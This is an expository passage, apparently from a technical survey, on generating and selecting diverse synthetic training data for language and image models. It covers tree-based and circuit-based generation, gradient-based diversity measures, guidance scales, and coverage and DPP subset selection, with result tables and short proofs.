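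The fairest comparison is with the repeated prompt, which used the same generator and the same number of examples. The tree raised accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points over it. Some of that gain might disappear with a better baseline, since the repeated prompt ran at a temperature of 0.7, which narrows output. The human-written sets have fewer than 8,000 problems each, so comparisons with them reflect size as well as diversity. On MATH, the repeated prompt's data was much less varied than the human-written data, yet both models learned more from the repeated prompt's data.

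The tree also sets the proportions of the data arbitrarily. Every leaf gets ten examples, so a branch that splits into ten values gets five times as many examples as one that splits into two, regardless of how common each branch is in real data.

In *CircuitSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the tree is too rigid when categories overlap. For example, if a tree has separate branches for mammals and river animals, otters belong on both, so the branches are no longer exclusive. They also object that a tree offers no formal guarantee about how often anything appears.

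Their alternative separates the plan for an example from its wording. A large language model writes 100,000 examples, each with a plan that lists its attributes, and a checker removes plans that break the developer's rules (for instance, that no male patient is pregnant). The researchers then fit a *probabilistic circuit* to the remaining plans. It models how attributes occur together and is simple enough that they can calculate the exact probability of any combination. They build the rules into its structure, so a forbidden plan has zero probability.

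The developer can also require a minimum share for a rare attribute. The program then finds the distribution that meets this minimum while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one it learned. Suppose 0.5% of plans involve an otter and the developer wants 5%. The smallest change makes every otter plan ten times as likely and scales down all other plans by the same factor, so otter plans keep their usual mix of seasons and activities. Finally, a smaller language model turns each plan into text, and a filter blocks words incompatible with the plan.

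The table gives results for WebNLG, a dataset of sentences that state facts about people and places. *Rare-combination coverage* measures how many of the unusual attribute combinations appear in the output.

| Method | Valid outputs (%) | Rare-combination coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 76.4 | 15.2 |
| TreeSynth | 96.8 | 35.2 |
| Circuit not trained on the large model's plans | 100.0 | 10.5 |
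| CircuitSynth without built-in rules | 88.4 | 38.2 |
| CircuitSynth | 100.0 | 52.1 |

In the third row, rules alone removed every invalid example, but coverage was lower than the plain language model's, so the output was valid but narrow. CircuitSynth has an advantage in the comparison with TreeSynth, because Cheng and colleagues optimised their circuit for coverage of rare attributes and chose tasks with explicit rules. Few developers could write such rules for mathematics problems or open conversation.

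### Finding gaps through gradients

Jung and colleagues look for variety in how training examples change a model. Each example moves the model's weights in the direction that reduces its loss fastest, which is opposite the gradient ∇ℓ. If two examples *z* and *z′* move the weights in similar directions, training on one also helps with the other. A small training step on *z* reduces the loss on *z′* by an amount roughly proportional to ∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*z′*). A dataset with varied gradients should therefore help with a wider range of new problems.

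They measure this variety by computing each example's gradient in a small language model with half a billion parameters. They scale every gradient to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. *G-Vendi* is the Vendi score of these compressed gradients, with the dot product of two gradients as the similarity between their examples. It is low when most examples push the weights in a few shared directions.

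G-Vendi ranked the two persona datasets correctly, with a score of 63.2 for the one with varied seeds and 51.9 for the one with varied personas. Across many sets of 100,000 mathematics problems from the same pool, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi score of ordinary embeddings.

Prismatic Synthesis uses the same gradients to decide which new examples to keep:

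1. Group the existing examples into clusters by their gradients, with about one cluster per 100 examples.
2. Show a language model five random examples and ask it for new ones.
3. Keep a new example only if it falls in the smaller half of the clusters.
4. Add the survivors to the pool and repeat.

The five examples keep the new problems similar in form to the existing ones, and the third step widens the pool. But a wrong solution can also produce an unusual gradient, so a rule that favours sparse clusters may favour errors. For mathematics, the researchers had a model solve each new problem three times and kept it only if at least two answers agreed.

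They started with 94,000 problems and ended with a dataset of a million, called PrismMath. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 32 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on PrismMath and compared it with models of the same size trained on solutions by DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

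| Benchmark | PrismMath-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker2-7B | OpenR1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 30.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| MATH² | 81.0 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K Platinum | 96.0 | 89.9 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
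| Average | 75.3 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 71.1 |

PrismMath-7B beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six of the seven tests and scored highest of the four models on four of them. The competing models also had the advantage of solutions checked against known answers. Some of the leads are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a lead of 2.4 percentage points is less than one question. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on R1's solutions, so R1 contributed indirectly to PrismMath.

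The datasets also differ in more than diversity, so a better test of the method is to remove it. When Jung and colleagues generated problems from random examples alone, accuracy levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Adding personas improved accuracy below about 5,000 problems, but accuracy soon reached the same plateau. With the gradient rule, accuracy was still rising beyond 100,000 problems.

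Li and colleagues, who proposed the coverage score based on a model's internal features, object that gradients depend on one version of one model and transfer poorly to others. But Prismatic Synthesis found that replacing the small model with one from another family gave similar rankings of datasets (a rank correlation of 0.90), and the new rankings predicted accuracy just as well. Using a version that had not been tuned to follow instructions reduced the correlation with accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77, so the choice of model still matters.

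In their own method, Li and colleagues compare a small dataset with a large collection of text relevant to the task and list the features that only the large collection activates. For each missing feature, they give a language model a description and have it write a few candidate examples. They then prompt the model with one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, to guide what it writes next, and keep only the new examples that pass a threshold. A chatbot trained on 2,000 of these examples did about as well on an instruction-following test as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method, MAGPIE. The method can't find features that are missing from both the dataset and the large collection, and it counts a feature as present after a single example.

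### Guidance and the number of images

Developers can get more varied pictures from an image model by weakening guidance, the setting that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reports that guidance from a classifier raised precision and lowered recall. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* shows how much this trade-off matters for training, in a 90-class experiment that added synthetic pictures to real photographs to even out the class sizes. The table gives the resulting classifier's accuracy, in per cent, at four guidance scales.

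| Guidance scale | All classes | Classes with over 100 real photographs | Classes with 20 to 100 | Classes with under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| 7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.5 |

Accuracy falls faster as guidance grows. Each extra unit of guidance lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points between 2 and 4, 0.8 between 4 and 7, and 1.2 between 7 and 10. Classes with few real photographs lose the most because they depend most on synthetic ones. Accuracy was still rising slightly as guidance fell to 2, the lowest setting tested, so the best value may be below 2, though it can't be 0 because the model then ignores the prompt.

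Very strong guidance can reduce realism as well as variety. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that strong guidance magnifies small errors in the model's predictions until samples leave the support of the data. Guidance therefore trades variety for realism only over a middle range, and beyond that range both get worse.

The best setting also depends on how many pictures the developer needs. In a second set of experiments, on four other datasets, the classifiers had only 1 to 16 real examples per class and far fewer synthetic pictures than in the first set. A guidance scale of 10 gave higher accuracy than a scale of 2 on all four datasets. The researchers suggest that with so few pictures, each one has to be clear and correct, and variety matters less.

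A simple calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose strong guidance always gives a usable picture but produces only 10 kinds, while weak guidance produces 100 kinds but half its pictures are unusable. In both cases, all kinds are equally likely. Ten pictures then contain on average 6.5 usable kinds with strong guidance and 4.9 with weak guidance. For a thousand pictures, the averages are about 10 with strong guidance and 99 with weak guidance. Weak guidance gives more usable kinds on average from 18 pictures onward.

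This may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets of experiments also differed in how the classifier was trained. In the first set it learned from scratch, while in the second the researchers retrained only the last layer of a classifier already trained on a large collection of real photographs. That classifier had already learned a good deal about how objects vary, so it may have needed varied pictures less.

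The same reasoning explains why the settings that produce the best-looking pictures can be wrong for training. Someone who wants an illustration looks at a few pictures and keeps one, so it helps if most are attractive and doesn't matter if they are all alike. A classifier trains on every picture, and after the first hundred clear portraits of an otter, it gains little from the next hundred. It may learn more from an odd angle or a half-hidden animal, even if the picture looks worse.

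Cleaner separation between classes can also be misleading. *EMGFlow* (Jiang, Dai and Han, 2026) generated electrical signals from arm muscles to train systems that recognise hand gestures. The paper tested guidance scales from 1 to 2.5 and used 1, which adds no extra guidance, as the default. It found that signals whose gestures seemed easy to tell apart did not always train better classifiers.

Larger synthetic datasets keep helping if the generator's output is varied enough. *CLUE* (2025), an image generator with an adjustable diversity setting, supplied all the training data for a three-class classifier. Increasing the number of synthetic images from 2,700 to 27,000 raised the classifier's score from 78.5% to 83.2%.

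### Sampling where examples are rare

Weakening guidance only stops it from suppressing rare pictures. Other methods steer a generator towards *low-density regions*, where real examples are uncommon. These methods risk producing unrealistic pictures, because density is also low outside the support.

Suppose a generator produces 89.9% ordinary pictures, 10% rare but realistic ones and 0.1% with serious faults. Sampling in proportion to the square root of these probabilities, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2, changes the shares to 73.2%, 24.4% and 2.4%. Rare pictures are now 2.4 times as common, but faulty ones are 24 times as common. A method that favours rare pictures therefore also needs a way to pull samples back towards real data.

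*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that these methods rely on assumptions about the dataset, such as some classes having very few examples, and ignore whether a rare picture is useful for training the model. For example, a photograph can be rare because of an odd reflection that has nothing to do with the animal in it.

*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) generates more images for underrepresented parts of a dataset while keeping them as close as possible to the original distribution. The goal is to help the underrepresented groups without lowering accuracy on the others.

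### Starting from real images

A developer who has real photographs can use them to bring the generator's output closer to the target distribution. *Real-Fake* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an influential early attempt, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the real dataset and made three further changes.

The first was an extra term in the loss. A diffusion model's usual loss is the average squared error in its noise predictions. The new term averages the errors over a batch *before* squaring them:

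‖(1/*N*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ‖² ≤ (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ‖²,

where *e*ᵢ is the error for picture *i*. If two pictures have errors of +1 and −1, the usual loss is 1 and the new term is 0. If both errors are +1, each is 1. The new term therefore penalises errors that shift the whole batch in one direction, such as making every picture too bright. It compares averages only, so it does little to ensure that the batch has the right spread.

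The second change was to build the prompt from the class name, a caption of a real photograph and the average embedding of several photographs from the class. The third was to start generation from a noisy version of a real photograph instead of pure noise.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the changes on 100 ImageNet classes, training classifiers on synthetic pictures alone. Pictures from the original model gave an accuracy of 66.0%, and fine-tuning the model on real photographs raised this to 73.3%. Adding the new loss term, which matches distributions, raised it only to 73.8%. Starting from real photographs gave 76.3% without any fine-tuning, and all the changes together gave 80.0%. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on real photographs and starting from them, and very little came from the new loss term.

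On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the full method reached 70.9% with 1.3 million synthetic pictures, the same number as in the real set. With ten times as many, it reached 76.0%, compared with 79.6% for the real photographs. On three of four collections of unusual test images, including sketches, the larger synthetic set did slightly better than the real one.

A generator that stays close to real photographs can end up copying them. To reduce copying, *Augmented Conditioning* changes what the generator receives, which is a class name and the embedding of a real photograph. It mixes the embeddings of two photographs from the same class, then deletes 40% of the resulting numbers at random. The deletion rate sets the balance between fidelity and diversity. With no deletion, the pictures were all much like the original photograph. When everything was deleted, the generator had only the class name,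 and it sometimes drew the wrong object or used an unsuitable style.

Accuracy on the 90-class test was 66.9% with mixing and deletion, compared with 63.0% when the generator received one intact photograph. For the classes with the fewest real examples, accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 55.3%. The images generated from intact photographs had the better FID, at 20.2 compared with 20.4, so choosing by FID would have meant picking the less useful images.

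### Generating near hard examples

GenDataAgent lets the classifier influence what the generator makes. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to the real dataset in much the same way as in *Real-Fake*, and first trains the classifier on real photographs alone. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the real photographs to whose correct class the classifier gives the lowest probability.
2. Have a language model make small changes to their captions, so that a cat on a couch becomes a cat on a velvet cushion.
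3. Generate pictures from the new captions and discard likely outliers.
4. Train the classifier on the real and synthetic pictures together.

The variety comes from the captions, and each caption starts from a real photograph, which keeps the pictures near the target. Li and colleagues limit each caption change to about ten words because longer rewrites could produce more outliers. They keep guidance at 7.5, where earlier methods typically used 2, because they prefer clear pictures and strong guidance does less harm when the prompts vary.

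To find outliers, they compare the classifier's gradients for each picture at three points in training. They assume that gradients for a useful picture start large and shrink as the classifier learns it, so they discard the pictures whose gradients change least. Easy pictures may also have steady gradients, so this step could remove some good pictures too.

On 100 ImageNet classes, training on real photographs alone gave 87.4% accuracy. Adding a fixed set of synthetic pictures raised it to 88.6%, and concentrating on hard photographs raised it to 89.1%. Changing the captions brought it to 89.9%, and removing outliers brought it to 90.1%. On five datasets of pets, birds, flowers and food, the full method beat real photographs alone by 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points.

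Choosing the pictures carefully also reduced the number needed. With one synthetic picture for every ten real ones, the method did as well as or better than a fixed set with equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures. Making the fixed set ten times larger made some classifiers worse.

Concentrating on hard photographs is risky. A photograph may be hard only because its label is wrong, and the generator will then make more pictures of the wrong thing. The method also doesn't always help the weakest classes. On one of the bird datasets, the ratio of the lowest class accuracy to the highest was 0.00 both before and after using it, so at least one species remained almost impossible to recognise.

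### Searching for quality and diversity together

All the methods so far rely on random draws from a generator. *Quality-diversity search* instead looks through a generator's possible outputs for the best example of each kind. *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (Chang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024) applied it to StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture of a face. In a random sample of these faces, a classifier recognised only 9.4% as having dark skin.

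The developer first describes the kinds of variety wanted, using pairs of phrases such as "light skin" and "dark skin". Chang and colleagues used four pairs, for skin tone, gender presentation, hair length and age. CLIP, the model that links images and text, measures where a face falls between the two phrases in each pair, and the program divides the possible combinations of positions into cells. CLIP also measures quality by comparing each face with descriptions of a detailed photograph and a fake or discoloured one.

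From a latent code θ, the search tries new codes of the form

θ′ = θ + |*c*₀|∇*f* + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ∇*m*ⱼ,

where *f* is quality, the *m*ⱼ are the four scales and the *c*'s are random numbers. The absolute value means that every step aims to improve quality, while the steps along the other scales can go either way. The program saves a face if its cell is empty or if it is better than the one already there. It also learns which combinations of steps have led to improvements and tries more like them. A penalty discourages codes that are far from typical ones, because StyleGAN2 tends to produce distorted faces there.

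Of the resulting 50,000 faces, 25.2% were recognised as dark-skinned, and the share recognised as old rose from 37.0% to 45.7%. The search did not retrain StyleGAN2, so the generator could already produce these faces but rarely did so by chance.

Variety fell in viewing angle, a scale that the researchers had not asked for. The share of faces seen from the front rose from 54.5% to 68.0%, while the share in profile fell from 12.6% to 5.8%. Some combinations also remained scarce, including faces that CLIP rated as both dark-skinned and feminine. Chang and colleagues note that no one can list every relevant scale in advance, and that the search will fail if the generator never learned to draw a certain kind of face.

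The search affected trained models much less than it affected the data. The researchers trained face-recognition networks first on synthetic faces and then on a real dataset with few dark-skinned people. Accuracy on dark-skinned faces was 88.08% without synthetic data, 88.69% with randomly sampled faces and 88.94% with faces from the search. Most of the improvement came from adding synthetic faces, and spreading them out better added only 0.25 percentage points. Accuracy on light-skinned faces was practically the same with either synthetic set.

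## Choosing a spread-out subset after generation

Quality-diversity search selects during generation which points to keep. Most developers use a simpler method, generating a large pool with an ordinary generator and then choosing from it.

Researchers generate more than they need partly because much of the raw output is unusable. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that roughly 20% to 50% of outputs failed at individual stages, depending on the stage and the software involved. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) generated 320,000 mathematics problems with each of four methods and had a model attempt every problem 16 times. The model failed all 16 attempts on most problems, and about 80,000 problems per method passed the researchers' filter.

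Much of the remaining data is repetitive. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, cut 78,000 synthetic instructions to 26,000 by removing those that meant nearly the same thing as others. It did this instead of raising the temperature, which would have lowered quality. A program that selects from a finished pool can avoid such repetition by comparing each candidate with those it has already selected.

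*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, which removes near-duplicates, discards text to which a reference model assigns low probability, checks the format and scores what is left with a judge model. These steps only remove bad or redundant examples. Three other algorithms choose a set of a given size that is well spread as a whole.

### Taking the farthest point

*k-center selection* looks for the *k* examples that make the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest chosen one as small as possible. This is the fill distance, on which Climaco and Garcke's bound on the worst error depends. Finding the best set takes too long for large pools, so developers use a greedy rule:

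1. Start with any example.
2. Add the example that is farthest from its nearest chosen one.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *k*.

The running time grows with the pool size times *k*, according to *Cold PAWS* (2023). *QDSB* (2026) states that the largest remaining distance is guaranteed to be at most twice the smallest that any *k* examples could achieve.

To prove this, suppose the rule stops with some example *p* at distance *r* from its nearest chosen example. Every example the rule added was at least *r* from the earlier ones, since otherwise it would have added *p* instead. So *p* and the *k* chosen examples are all at least *r* apart. In any other set of *k* centres, some centre must be the nearest one to two of these *k* + 1 examples, and it is at least *r*/2 from one of them.

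The rule can be as bad as the guarantee allows. For example, the pool could be the whole numbers from 0 to 8, with *k* equal to 2. If the rule starts at 0, it adds 8, which leaves 4 at a distance of 4 from the nearest chosen point. Choosing 2 and 6 would leave no number farther than 2 from a chosen point.

A more serious problem is that the farthest example is often a mistake. Suppose the managers of the nature reserve have 10,000 generated photographs and want 500. Suppose also that 100 are garbled, each in its own way, and that each of these is farther from every other photograph than any two good photographs are from each other. The rule will select all 100, so garbled photographs will make up 20% of the selection, compared with 1% of the pool.

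*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with real photographs. The early choices included aeroplanes against deep green or black backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars and birds half hidden by bushes and fences. Classifiers trained on small selections were very inaccurate. When the researchers corrupted some photographs, the rule chose noisy and blurred ones.

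One remedy, from *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019), is to sample at random from the (1 + ε)*z* farthest examples, where *z* is the maximum number of outliers in the pool. With *z* = 100 and ε = 0.5, at least 50 of the 150 candidates are not outliers. The guarantee then requires more than *k* centres. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) instead lets the algorithm leave a limited number of examples uncovered.

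### Covering the most neighbours

*Maximum coverage* treats outliers in the opposite way, picking isolated ones last. It aims to cover as much of the pool as possible with *k* examples, where a chosen example covers itself and every example whose similarity to it is above some threshold. The greedy rule repeatedly picks the example that covers the most uncovered ones, and an isolated outlier covers only itself.

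This greedy rule covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best *k* examples would. At each step, adding all of the best *k* would close the gap in coverage between the greedy set and the best *k*, so at least one of them would close 1/*k* of it. The greedy rule picks the example that adds the most coverage, so it closes at least that much. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, which is less than 37%. *Approximate k-Cover in Hypergraphs* (2019) describes a sampling algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the same ratio.

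The result depends heavily on the threshold. If it is too low, one generic example covers the whole pool, and if it is too high, every example covers only itself.

*Adaptive Coverage Sampling*, which Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced in April 2025, finds the threshold automatically. The developer sets the number of examples, *k*, and the share of the pool to cover, *c*. The program then works as follows:

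1. Compute an embedding for each text and the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Try a threshold and link the pairs above it.
3. Choose *k* examples with the greedy rule and measure the share of the pool they cover.
4. If the share is at least *c*, try a higher threshold, and otherwise a lower one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the range each time, to find the highest threshold that reaches *c*.

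The highest workable threshold is best because each chosen example then closely resembles the examples it represents. The binary search relies on coverage never increasing as the threshold rises. Tavakkol and colleagues prove that this holds for the best possible choice of *k* examples, because raising the threshold can only remove links. With the greedy rule, coverage could in principle increase as the threshold rises, but it did not in their tests on handwritten digits and film reviews.

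Two limits keep the links meaningful. Each example can have at most 2*cn*/*k* neighbours, where *n* is the pool size. For a pool of 5,000 with *k* = 500 and *c* = 0.9, the limit is 18, twice the average needed to reach the target. The threshold can't fall below 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees. If the program still can't reach the target at 0.707, it returns the *k* examples it found at that threshold.

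In the tests on digits and reviews, accuracy was highest when the coverage target was about 0.7 to 0.9 and fell at 1, which is full coverage. Tavakkol and colleagues suggest that full coverage brings in noisy or irrelevant examples, and they used 0.9 from then on.

For the main experiments, they used text that GPT-3.5 had written for three tasks: telling positive from negative film reviews (a pool of 5,000), identifying which of 64 relations links two things named in a sentence (a pool of 5,120), and labelling names in text about AI as one of 14 types. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 108 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes and averaged five runs.

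On all three tasks, a model trained on about 10% of the pool matched one trained on all of it. On the reviews, scores approached or passed those from the full pool as the subsets grew. On the first two tasks, the method also beat random selection and *k*-means selection (taking the text nearest the centre of each cluster) at every subset size. On the third, every method, including random selection, matched the full pool with about 17% of it, which suggests that the pool was so repetitive that the selection method made little difference.

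The pools were small, and random selection is harder to beat on large, varied ones. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods for choosing 10,000 examples from two large instruction collections, and none consistently beat random selection by more than 1%. With pools of millions of examples, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods did worse than random selection, although one based on a model's internal representations did better. *Chasing Random* (2024) also found that selecting examples often took more computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection.

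A spread-out subset covers the synthetic pool, which may differ from the real data. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) chooses examples so that the subset's covariance, which describes its spread in every direction, matches that of real data. The paper proves that for linear models trained on both real and synthetic data, a mismatch in covariance affects the error but a mismatch in averages does not, as long as the real dataset isn't too small. In its image experiments, matching covariance did at least as well as rival methods. But *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) found covariance matching 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points worse than random selection with images from each of three generators.

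### Trading quality against similarity

Neither greedy rule considers how good an example is. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) combines quality and variety in one formula. It gives each possible subset a probability proportional to the determinant of a table *L*, with one row and one column for each example in the subset. The entry for examples *i* and *j* is

*L*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ,

where *q* is an example's quality and *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two examples, equal to 1 for an example and itself. For two examples, the determinant is

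*q*₁²*q*₂²(1 − *K*₁₂²).

Suppose the managers have already chosen a portrait of an otter with quality 1. Adding a second portrait with quality 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first gives the pair a determinant of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Adding instead a dimmer picture of an otter swimming, with quality 0.8 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first, gives 0.8² × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.63. The process is therefore more than three times as likely to choose the swimming otter as the second portrait, and the swimming otter would remain the more likely choice at any quality above about 0.44.

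Geometrically, each example is an arrow whose length is its quality, and similar examples point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, which is zero if two of them point the same way. Finding the subset with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so programs again work greedily, adding whichever example increases the determinant most.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, added a setting λ between 0 and 1 and maximised

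λ Σ log *q*ᵢ + (1 − λ) log det(*K*).

In the otter example, the near-duplicate overtakes the swimming otter once λ exceeds about 0.88.

They chose 10,000 of the 50,000 examples in each of two synthetic instruction sets, Alpaca and the more varied UltraChat, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the chosen examples. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model.

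| Training examples | Alpaca (%) | UltraChat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 21 | 64 |
| Random | 18 | 57 |
| DPP, gradients scaled to equal length | 26 | 58 |
| DPP, unscaled gradients | 8 | 54 |
| Longest answers | 39 | 64 |
| DPP with answer length as quality (λ = 0.9) | 41 | 64 |

Spreading the examples out helped on Alpaca but hardly at all on UltraChat, which was already varied. Choosing the longest answers helped far more, though part of that gain arose because GPT-4, the judge, tends to prefer long answers. The outlier problem probably also explains the poor result for unscaled gradients, since an example with an extreme gradient is far from everything else. In earlier trials, Wang and colleagues had found that searching for varied gradients favoured examples with short answers. The model trained on this selection gave answers averaging 34 tokens, compared with 90 for random selection.

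### Screening before spreading

Developers can remove garbled examples before choosing a subset, but a filter for realism will miss examples that look ordinary and have wrong answers. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested how well coverage predicts usefulness when labels contain errors, in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*. They gave real texts artificial labels with known errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, coverage scored 0.519 at telling helpful additions from harmful ones. A score that also took the errors into account reached 0.99.

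They then built a selection method around this result and tried it on 4,096 generated solutions to mathematics problems, 65% of them verified as correct. They ranked the solutions by an estimate of how much a small training step on each would reduce a model's loss on 512 real problems. The method then selects solutions one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most coverage. It chooses the first from the top two in the ranking, the second from the top four, and so on.

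With 128 solutions chosen this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 87.34% of test problems correctly, compared with 85.19% when choosing by coverage alone. The difference is about 22 of the 1,024 problems. The best rival method, which ranked solutions by a similar estimate and ignored coverage, reached 86.07%. With 512 solutions, the rival method matched the combined one, while choosing by coverage alone was 2.99 percentage points worse. Screening therefore seems to have mattered more than coverage, at least in a pool where a third of the answers had not been verified.

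### What strict filters remove

A strict quality filter can make varied generated data less diverse, because rare examples often score badly. Havrilla and colleagues measured how many kinds of problem their filter removed. The filter kept a problem only if the model solved it in between 10% and 90% of its attempts. To count the kinds, they labelled each problem with up to three skills from a list of 100 mathematical skills, such as factoring polynomials, and counted the different combinations.

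| Method, after 100,000 problems | Skill combinations before filter | After filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the original problems at random | 4,250 | 2,000 |
| Favour rare skill combinations and hard problems | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The filter removed 53% of the combinations in the first case and 40% in the second. Removing that many problems by any method would lose some combinations, and others may have appeared only in impossible problems. Deleting the same number of problems at random would have shown how much of the loss was due to which problems the filter removed.

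Keeping only correct answers also shifts the data toward easy problems. If a model solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 5%, a hundred attempts at each leave 90 solutions to the easy problem and 5 to the hard one. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that when a model trains on its own filtered solutions, this imbalance grows each round until solutions to hard problems almost disappear.

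For images, developers often keep the pictures that CLIP rates as the best match for their class name. *Diffusion Curriculum* (2024) tried this with pictures generated to supplement photographs from wildlife cameras, which are often dark or badly framed. A stricter threshold kept more typical-looking animals that were less like the original photographs. The classifier then did worse on test photographs from the same distribution but better on those from a different one. A higher CLIP score also doesn't always mean a picture is more useful for training. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that filtering by CLIP score improved results, but CLIP on average rated synthetic pictures higher than real photographs that were better for training.

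Diversity filters can also be too strict. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a similarity limit of 0.85 left only 197 training examples about education. Relaxing the limit to 0.90 raised the classifier's score to 44.9% and still kept the generator's ideas from becoming repetitive.

Careful filtering doesn't have to remove rare examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model checked 31,777 questions about German law against the text of the statutes and kept 23,905. The paper reports that this review mainly removed noise and redundancy, and did not suppress the rare questions that combine several sections of a law. The model checked whether each question was valid, which does not depend on how common that kind of question is.

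A narrower set can also be worth using if the discarded material is poor enough. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained billion-parameter models on German text, using either a broad random sample or a strictly filtered core repeated 3.6 times to reach the same length. The average score from one judge model was 5.84 out of 10 for the random sample and 6.23 for the filtered core.

When rare examples matter, the developer can reserve part of the final set for them. *Task-Conditioned Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Machine Learning Performance* (2026), which covers agricultural predictions, fills part of the set with examples that satisfy a teacher model and draws the rest from the remaining candidates without applying the teacher's criteria. The developer can also filter within groups. Havrilla and colleagues chose a varied set of skill combinations and then took hard but solvable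 problems from each. A model trained on about 32,000 examples chosen this way scored 45.5% on competition problems, up to 3 percentage points better than with random selection and close to the 47% achieved with all 500,000 solutions.

Choosing from a pool can make a rare kind more common, but it can't supply a kind that the generator never produced. If 0.07% of the generated photographs show an otter, the managers need a pool of about 71,000 to get 50 otter photographs. If the share is zero, no pool is large enough, and Adaptive Coverage Sampling could still reach full coverage of the pool even though it contains no otters.

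## What experiments find when the diversity of training data is varied

Researchers can test whether more diverse training data produces a better model by making several datasets that differ in diversity, keeping everything else the same, and training the same model on each. Correlations between diversity scores and accuracy can't settle the question, because the datasets usually differ in other ways too. Keeping everything else the same is hard, because more diverse datasets also tend to contain a larger number of distinct examples, harder examples, or examples less like the target data.

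### Altered photographs

Long before developers could generate training images, they enlarged small datasets by *augmentation*, which means altering existing photographs, for instance by rotating them or blanking out a square. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) compared 204 augmentations of CIFAR-10 and 223 of ImageNet in *Affinity and Diversity*, keeping the network and the number of training steps the same within each dataset.

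They gave every augmentation two scores. *Affinity* measures closeness to the original data. A network trained on unaltered photographs classifies validation photographs with and without the alteration, and

Affinity = accuracy on altered photographs − accuracy on unaltered ones.

If the network gets 90% of the unaltered photographs right and 72% of the altered ones, Affinity is −18 percentage points. *Diversity* is the final loss from training on the altered photographs. The reasoning is that varied data are harder to fit.

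Neither score alone predicted accuracy. Rotating half the CIFAR-10 pictures by 45 degrees had an Affinity below −15 points, yet it raised test accuracy more than 2 points above the 89.7% reached with unaltered pictures. Among augmentations with similar Affinity, those with higher Diversity generally did better, and among those with similar Diversity, higher Affinity generally helped. When the researchers rotated pictures by 60 degrees and increased the share they rotated from 10% to 90%, Affinity fell steadily, while accuracy peaked at an intermediate share. *DivAug* (2021), a follow-up, also found that the two qualities conflict to some extent, and suggested there might be a "sweet spot" between them.

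A weakness of the Diversity score is that training loss also rises when an alteration destroys information. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that a program that only maximised Diversity would erase the pictures.

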